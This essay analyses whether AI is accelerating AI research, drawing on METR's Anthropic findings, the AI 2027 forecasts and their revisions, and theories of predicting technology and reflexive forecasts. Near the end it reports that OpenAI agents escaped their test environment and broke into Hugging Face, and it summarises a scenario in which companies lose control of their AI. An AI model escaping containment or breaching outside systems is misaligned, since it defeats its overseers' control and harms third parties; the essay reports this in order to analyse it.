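Anthropic has since proposed a more direct measure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* recommends that each company report how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI R&D work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

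That share has grown fast, but it could not double the pace of research by itself. If Claude took over 26 per cent of the work and needed no human time for it, the remaining 74 per cent would still limit the company to 1.35 times its old speed. For AI to account for most of a doubling, it must also speed up the work that people lead. If part of Claude's 26 per cent is extra projects that nobody would otherwise have started, Claude saves even less human time.

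Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last parts of the research are no harder to automate than the first. Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

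Patel cites a sevenfold rise in spending on AI coding among OpenAI's heaviest users, which could mean a large or a very small gain in researchers' output. If each tenfold increase in spending doubles a researcher's output, a sevenfold increase multiplies it by about 1.8, but if each tenfold increase adds only 10 per cent, a sevenfold increase adds about 8 per cent.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

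Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster a company is progressing. The two companies may use AI differently, or Anthropic may have started from a slower period. They also use different internal indexes to measure progress, and METR's estimates show how much the choice of scale can matter.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). His remark and the October finding could both be true. If other sources of progress are contributing less, AI could supply a large part of the gains while the overall pace stays the same. The lab's progress may also have sped up after it collected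 the October data, but Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that would show this.

### What remains of the sceptics' case

In September 2026 a sceptic could still reasonably say that public models showed no lasting acceleration. Naam had just asked in the title of an essay where the "intelligence explosion" was, and he estimated that the loop was far too weak to sustain itself.

METR's finding makes the sceptics' position hard to defend for Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks. Even the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models is an acceleration, and only the lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, comes close to their position. The finding also shows that outsiders may notice an acceleration late, because the models that reveal it are still inside the company. Sceptics can still point out that the finding covers one company and one year, and that Google DeepMind saw nothing similar in its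 own data.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has officially passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. But METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes a relatively slow stretch, so twice that average could be less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

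METR's measurement for 2026 also fits both a steady doubled pace and a runaway, in which the pace keeps rising. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace from 2027 to 2029, it will make six years' worth of progress at the old rate in those three years. If its pace doubles every year instead, to 4, 8 and 16 times the old rate, it will make 28 years' worth. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her argument about easy ideas is also a reason to doubt a runaway, since AI has to keep getting more useful just to hold progress at twice the old rate.

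METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This may be the most important result for a forecaster, because scarce computing power is one of the main reasons to expect the loop to stall. It is also among the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Benchmark scores will take time to show whether the finding holds, because researchers need months to turn a better assistant into a better model. Anthropic's researchers did much of the work behind the October figure with weaker models than they have now, so any effect of the newest models will appear only in later ones.

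## AI 2027 and its changing dates

Five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. This small forecasting group had become famous in April 2025 for a scenario in which this also happened in 2027. Between the two forecasts, it moved its dates several years later and then most of the way back, publishing its reasons each time.

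### The most likely year and the median

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional AI company. Its AI agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025 and automate much of its coding in early 2026. During 2027 they go from doing all the coding to being superintelligent, which would be a sharp singularity. The story has one ending in which the companies keep racing and lose control of their AI, and another in which they slow down and stay in control.

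The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a similar story about the years up to 2026, in which he correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. For *AI 2027*, the team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. It also ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

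The team chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, but on balance they expected a later date. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 10 per cent chance of happening before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spread the rest over later decades. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median falls in 2029. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the team kept the earlier year partly because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

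Newspapers later missed this distinction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the *Guardian* and others for exaggerating the delay by comparing the old most likely year with newer medians. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything did move later, by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Measuring from 2027 instead of from his April 2025 median adds another year to the apparent delay.

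The story's details are a poor basis for judging it, and the pace of events is a fairer test. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the team had seen no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. Doing so takes many specific guesses, and if a story contains 20 independent guesses that are each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them come true is only 12 per cent.

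### How the model works

The group replaced its original forecasting model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates thousands of possible futures and records when each one passes a series of milestones. The main ones are:

1. An automated coder, for which an AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than do without it.
2. A superhuman AI researcher, which makes the human researchers unnecessary too.
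3. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
4. Superintelligence, which is as far above the best humans as twice the distance between them and the median professional.

The model originally predicted when the automated coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to a guessed threshold. It allowed each doubling to be easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Coding is only part of research, so the second milestone also depends on what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. With better taste, the same computing power produces more progress.

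Taste also largely determines whether progress keeps accelerating after AI replaces the researchers. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling in the new model takes 20 per cent longer than the last if only taste improves. If the first doubling took four months, ten doublings would take 13 months at the old ratio and more than eight years at the new one. The new model's takeoffs are faster than that because computing power also grows, and in 38 per cent of its runs, improvements in taste alone were enough to make each doubling faster than the last.

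METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out a serious weakness in the first stage. Changing one setting, for which nobody has good data, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last.

In August 2026 the group began to give more weight to uplift instead. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from uplift minus 1, which is the extra speed that AI provides, and assume that it grows exponentially:

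waiting time = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's coding uplift, U is the uplift at which AI could replace the coders, and D is the doubling time of the extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and D at five months. The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

This method is less sensitive to bad data. If today's uplift were only 1.2, the higher of the two results from METR's follow-up trial, the date would be May 2029. At 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, it would be spring 2030. That two-year difference is small compared with the 21 years that depend on one setting in the older method. However, the doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, adjusted for the unusually strong Mythos model and for other researchers'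 doubts.

Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue growth all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the settings for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured what they already believed.

### Grading the first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, published in April 2025, the takeoff begins 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027, and ends after 33 months. At 65 per cent of the pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 and last about 18 months instead of a year. It could still contain a sharp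 singularity, which covers only the part after AI matches the best human researchers.

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, and after adjusting for this they projected a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their grade for the pace of progress also depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace, but the median over individual predictions was 84 per cent. Without the adjustment for slower growth, the takeoff would end in early 2030 at 58 per cent and in mid-2028 at 84 per cent.

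Some individual forecasts were close. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. But the scenario forecast that the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5 per cent. The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast the grader uses. Horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

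By the summer of 2026 the group had raised its overall grade to about 75 per cent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* rates the scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", as very accurate. The mid-2026 section was closer to a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects or given overwhelming priority to buying chips. Apart from public attention to AI, the measure furthest behind schedule was uplift, or how much AI helps researchers. This was partly because the authors had concluded that AI helped less in early 2025 than they first thought, so the scenario's starting estimate was too high.

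The takeoff in AI 2027 depends on uplift, or how much AI speeds up research. Revenue can run ahead of schedule without making research any faster, so averaging the two measures obscures how close the takeoff is. A forecast based only on uplift in August would have put the takeoff much later than the 75 per cent grade implied.

### Four revisions in a year

The table gives the overall forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland, including their adjustments to the model's output.

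| Forecast made | Milestone | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) |
| Late 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| Late 2025 | TED-AI | end of 2030 (Kokotajlo), start of 2035 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | about mid-2029 (Kokotajlo), about mid-2033 (Lifland) |
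| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 (all authors) |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 (range among authors) |

The delay in the forecast in late 2025 came mostly from corrections to the model. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns to research, and a bug had exaggerated the help from AI in that period. Another year came from treating computing power for experiments as a limit, and another from slower expected growth in chips and staff. The last year came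 from new estimates of the model's settings, and only 0.6 years of it reflected slower progress on time horizons than the group had expected.

New data mattered more in April. Kokotajlo and colleagues had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered this to 4 months, and Lifland to 4.5, because of METR's expanded task set and its results for newer models. They also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

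For the August forecasts, the forecasters agreed to assume that AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible. Previously, some of them had predicted what would actually happen, while others had predicted what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Part of any change from the earlier dates could therefore come from the new assumption.

### The November forecast

Lifland and colleagues start from the factor of 1.7 that they attribute to AI alone. One way to get it from METR's doubled pace and 80 per cent share is to divide the doubling on a logarithmic scale. AI then contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15.

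At a factor of 1.7, actual progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure that had been among the furthest behind in August. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, an acceleration this large by November 2026 had less than a 4 per cent chance. In August he had estimated a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. He and all his co-authors now expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much.

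They checked this with several simpler methods:

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
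| Use Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | during 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The two dates in the first row depend on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the settings. The dates in the fourth row depend on whether the calculation assumes that the employees' reports are accurate or that AI provided no meaningful help a year earlier.

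Most of the simple methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The dates could also all be too early, because the methods share much of their evidence. Two use employees' reports, and nearly all assume that Anthropic's recent progress is real and will last. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates would move later.

The February date comes from discarding every simulation that did not fit. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than 4% of runs remain. In these runs, several uncertain settings all happen to favour fast progress. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring that AI sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May gives a later date, because the runs that remain improve more slowly.

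### Those who disagree

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50 per cent. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He thinks many people who moved their dates after METR's report were making updates they should have made earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months. If he is right, the November revision was large because the old forecast was already out of date, and the report itself was less newsworthy than the reaction suggests.

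In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson considers it much more likely than before that research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more likely that there will be an intelligence explosion. A doubling of speed rules out the view that scarce computing power would stop AI labour from helping much. But a shortage could still limit progress later, when companies have far more AI labour for each chip, and the best new algorithms may appear only when training runs keep growing.

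*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a similar doubt about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. Many people with later dates accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but think it will still need data that other fields are slow to supply. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about that step. This matters for the 35 to 65 per cent forecast because it requires both steps before 2028. For example, someone who gives the first step a 60 per cent chance, and the second a 30 per cent chance if the first happens, should give TED-AI only an 18 per cent chance.

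Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out unusually fast growth in training compute as a major cause, but not growth in compute for experiments. Giving researchers more chips is more worthwhile when AI makes them more productive, so Anthropic probably did so. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, growth in experimental compute at twice its normal level would make progress 1.24 times as fast.

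This objection is strongest if the true acceleration is small. A factor of 1.24 from experiments leaves a factor of 1.6 to explain if progress doubled, but only 1.13 if progress rose 1.4-fold, which was METR's estimate when it included other developers' models. Tadepalli gets a result close to 1.13 from a survey at OpenAI, where the median researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from those answers that researchers work 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. A sevenfold uplift would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing frontier AI, which Tadepalli doubts its staff would accept.

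The survey also has a weakness, because it compares new AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. It covers OpenAI, too, whereas METR studied Anthropic. But asking people what they would give up may produce more careful answers than asking them for a multiple, and the difference between 1.3 and the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported is large enough to matter.

Naam compares the original scenario with data on daily work inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario's 80 per cent time horizons were 111 and 114 times as long as the companies' figures. OpenAI's time horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicted. Some of that gap comes from badly specified or impossible tasks, and the November forecast relies less on time horizons than earlier ones did. Even so, a company whose AI often fails at short, ordinary research tasks is unlikely to dismiss its researchers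 within a year.

Someone can accept part of the group's view without accepting its dates. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and scale. Since 2025, the group has changed its forecasts almost entirely on speed, and has continued to expect AI to automate its own development.

### How to judge a forecast that keeps moving

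Good forecasters should change their minds, but they should not be able to predict in which direction. If Kokotajlo had known in February 2025 that he would soon move his date later, he should have moved it at once. His median for TED-AI moved later four times in a row between January 2025 and January 2026, from 2027 to the end of 2030, and then moved earlier. The four moves in a row suggest that he reacted too slowly, but they could also be chance, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

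Some of the delay also comes from time passing. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, the median stays the same number of years away, so its date moves a year later for every year without the event. This explains at most nine months of the two and a half years that Kokotajlo's median moved after publication. The rest came from new evidence and from finding mistakes in the model.

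A sound forecast should also move only a limited amount in total. If someone gives an event a 30 per cent chance, the squares of all later changes in that probability should add up, on average, to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 by the time the answer is known. A rise to 60 per cent adds 0.09 to that sum, and a fall back to 30 adds another 0.09. One such rise and fall could be a fair response to conflicting evidence, but a forecaster who keeps making them is overreacting. Applying this test to the AI Futures Project would require tracking its probability for a fixed event and date, such as TED-AI before 2028, because the medians alone don't provide enough information.

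The November revision depended heavily on one report from METR. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4 per cent chance that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast and a 96 per cent chance that the factor was 1.2. The forecaster should move to even odds only if METR's findings were 24 times as likely under the first possibility as under the second. If they were only ten times as likely, the chance of 1.7 should rise to 29 per cent. A ratio of 24 is hard to justify from the published text, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 and readers cannot see its best evidence. Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7 goes further and treats that figure as certain.

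Alternatively, 4 per cent may never have been a sensible starting point. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Together with the corrections of late 2025 and the setting that could move a date by 21 years, this is good evidence that the model understated the uncertainty in its forecasts. A forecaster who had allowed for more ways of being wrong would have been less confident in August and changed the forecast less in November.

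The group's forecasts were more uncertain than its medians suggest. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving after October 2070. A shift of two or three years in the median is small compared with that range. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030, so a delay into the mid-2030s would count against his forecast far more than against Lifland's. Lifland had also been wary of the group's first model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and had preferred 2030. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later he expected the harder milestone in 2027, earlier than the model's date that he had considered too early.

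These forecasts will soon be tested again. In half of the simulations that match METR's estimate, a superhuman AI researcher exists by February 2027. If TED-AI does not exist by the end of 2027, the author who gave it 65 per cent will receive a Brier penalty of 0.42, and the one who gave it 35 per cent will receive 0.12. If it does exist, the penalties will be reversed. Neither forecast could be scored if there were a substantial deliberate slowdown, because the authors assumed there would be none.

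## Why people and AI working together are hard to predict

The AI Futures Project assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, so its forecast leaves out people's reactions. Anyone predicting what will actually happen has to account for those reactions and for discoveries that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that the discoveries alone make it impossible to predict the future scientifically.

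### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes his argument from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Its core has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
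2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defended step 2 by saying that people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. For example, anyone who could have written out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2023 would have proved it then. He conceded that this argument was not a logical proof, but said he had a proof elsewhere that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results.

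That version rules out only self-prediction. A faster machine watching from outside might still work out what a society would discover. But AI systems that do research are part of the society whose progress they would be predicting. If one of them worked out next year's best training method, its developer would use the method this year, and next year's best method would probably be something else.

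Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition, because it takes "future knowledge" to mean whatever nobody knows yet. People may still be able to predict a good deal about what others will come to accept. The essay also mentions a milder reply, that some people in the early twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build a set.

People can forecast the rate of progress without knowing what the discoveries will be, just as they could foresee television. AI researchers' prediction of when AI would solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis was off by about two decades, but it was logically possible for them to get the date right. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss accurately without knowing what the model would learn. Popper's argument applies to the content of discoveries, and he accepted that people can test social theories by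 predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

What the discoveries are still matters if the rate of progress depends on only a few of them. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of 100 independent improvements, each with a standard deviation equal to its average size. The standard deviation of the total is only 10 per cent of its average. If all the progress comes from one improvement, the figure is 100 per cent. Steady gains in efficiency probably have many small sources, so they are fairly predictable. Patel's forecast that AI will soon match the best experts in every field is harder to defend, because it relies on automated research finding a way for AI to learn on the job.

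### Predicting a system that is smarter than people

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. He offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could predict all of the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, but the system is assumed to be smarter than any person.

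The proof doesn't consider how long a prediction takes. A person with unlimited time and memory, like the one in Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh, could predict a superintelligent program's next decision by working through its code by hand, though this might take millions of years. The real limit is on predicting the program's decisions soon enough for the predictions to be useful.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions about such systems. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy also cites work on simple computer models whose large-scale behaviour is predictable, even though nobody can work out the details without running every step. He quotes Nick Bostrom, who doubted that everything beyond Vinge's horizon would be unpredictable. Bostrom expected a superintelligence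 to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought that its makers' values would largely determine what it did there.

Forecasting AI progress is more like predicting who will win a chess game than predicting the moves. If people set AI systems to improve software, the software will probably improve, whatever methods the systems choose. This reasoning fails when the systems do something their developers did not intend. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on its most advanced models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A forecaster who knew exactly how AI ability would grow would not have predicted this pause, because it depended on what the agents did and how people responded.

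### How far trends usually miss

Popper had a separate objection to extrapolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought people could predict eclipses because the solar system, unlike modern society, is isolated and repeats itself. He also distinguished laws from trends, which can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) treat the reliability of trends as an empirical question and measure how badly past trends have failed.

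Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount, μ, plus a random shock, n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks add up, so one bad year raises the expected cost in every later year. The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it from the last m yearly changes. A forecast t years ahead therefore has two sources of error. The new shocks contribute an amount proportional to t to the average squared error, and the mistake in μ contributes an amount proportional to t²/m. The typical error is

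K × √(t + t²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. With m = 6, which takes seven years of data, a five-year forecast has 2.8 times the error of a one-year forecast, and a ten-year forecast 4.8 times. When t is larger than m, the mistake in μ matters more than the new shocks.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They made more than 6,000 forecasts as if from various past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the five most recent yearly changes for each. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, once the model allowed a shock in one year to carry over partly into the next. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Experts have sometimes done worse. For several decades they underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by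 a factor of about three.

The study also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, with both measured in natural logarithms. This lets forecasters express the error in years. If a trend based on six yearly changes puts a milestone five years away, and the technology is improving by half or more each year, the date will typically be wrong by about 2.4 years. If AI behaved like these technologies, a trend that pointed to the end of 2031 would give a likely range of about mid-2029 to early 2034.

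All this assumes that the drift, μ, stays constant. If AI research doubled the pace of progress from now on, a milestone expected in five years would arrive in 2.5, and that change alone would cause an error as large as the usual one. If the pace kept rising, the error would grow faster still. Farmer and Lafond note that when the drift varies, squared errors can easily grow faster than t².

Forecasters can't fix this quickly by fitting a new trend, because data from before the change are now misleading and there are few data from after it. A five-year forecast based on one yearly change has an error about 80 per cent larger than one based on six. METR's evidence that Anthropic has doubled its pace covers about a year.

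The 53 technologies are also a poor guide to how likely such a change is. Computers have long helped engineers design better chips, but no technology in the study took over the work of the people who were improving it.

Replacing a trend in time with its main rival, Wright's law, doesn't help much. Under Wright's law, the cost of something falls as people produce more of it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one method misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount. Extra investment would make costs fall faster if they depend on production, but would have no effect if they depend only on time. Since both methods have predicted past costs about equally well, their record doesn't show how much a forecast that attracts investors could speed up progress.

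### How forecasts change the pace

A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the thing it forecasts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made correct economic forecasts impossible. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), illustrated it with a bank run, in which a false rumour that a bank is failing makes it fail. Forecasts can also defeat themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which then fills with drivers who believed the prediction.

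A forecast about AI can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely. If investors expect AI to replace most office work, they will pay for more chips, and the chips make faster progress more likely. Forecasts can also serve as plans. Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling regularly, a pattern that became known as Moore's law. From the 1990s, the chip industry published roadmaps of what its engineers would have to achieve, and by when, to keep the doubling going. A company that finished a new manufacturing machine two years early might have found no customers ready for it, so it made sense for everyone to aim at the same date. Moore's law held for so long partly because thousands of engineers were working to meet it.

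In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories said it was hard to predict how much automating AI research would speed up progress, and that society might need the option to buy time. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

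Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. This would allow at most four to six such generations a year. Ord's result on generation times implies that a fixed wait would rule out a blow-up date. A sharp singularity would still be possible if each generation was a large enough improvement, or if companies advanced in steps too small to trigger the wait.

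Governments had already intervened by then. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures affected who could use the models, but may not have slowed research inside the companies. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast covers the same months.

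A forecaster who wants to include a voluntary slowdown has to predict what companies will expect of one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that would each lose out by slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by racing whatever the others do, so its expectations don't matter. But if each would prefer to slow down as long as the others did too, expectations decide the outcome. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". Among trackers, a forecast of either a race or restraint comes true if it is widely believed.

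Reactions also take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise old tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Suppose a law takes two years to pass. If a forecast published in November 2026 predicts superhuman AI researchers in 2027, it can't lead to a law in time to stop them, but if it predicts them in 2032, it could. Companies can react much faster, as OpenAI did after the break-in.

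### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Morgenstern was too pessimistic, at least in theory. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. That same year, the economist Herbert Simon reached the same result for elections. Let p be the published probability of an event and R(p) its true probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is correct if p = R(p). Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so if R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, and publishing the value of p at that point gives a correct forecast.

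For example, suppose AI would have an 80 per cent chance of reaching some milestone by 2030 if nobody published a forecast. Higher published forecasts make governments more likely to intervene, so publishing a forecast p changes the chance to R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. A forecaster who publishes 0.8 will be wrong, because the true chance falls to 0.4. The forecast is self-consistent when p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53.

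The forecaster could also find this number by repeatedly revising the forecast. Publishing 0.8 makes the true chance 0.4, publishing 0.4 makes it 0.6, and the next values are 0.5 and 0.55. Each revision halves the distance to the answer. If people reacted so strongly that each extra point of published probability lowered the true chance by more than a point, the revisions would swing further from the answer each time.

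The table shows how much depends on the way people react.

| True chance after publishing p | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.8 − 0.5p | 0.53 |
| 0.8 − 0.25p | 0.64 |
| 0.8 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | none |
| p | any value |
| 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.4 |

To find the right number, the forecaster has to know how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that this is hard to know, so forecasters may never find a correct public prediction even when one exists. If governments react only half as strongly as the forecaster assumed, the correct forecast is 0.64. Publishing 0.53, the forecast based on the stronger reaction, would then make the true chance 0.67.

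A sudden reaction to a forecast can mean that no forecast is correct. Suppose a government will halt AI development if the leading forecast reaches 50 per cent, and that this would cut the chance of a singularity from 80 per cent to 10 per cent. Any forecast below 50 per cent is then too low, and any forecast of 50 per cent or more is too high. Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can handle even such jumps by choosing partly at random between forecasts, so that their predictions match outcomes on average. But they need many repeated cases to learn how, and a singularity would happen at most once. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a more general model of an economy, a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

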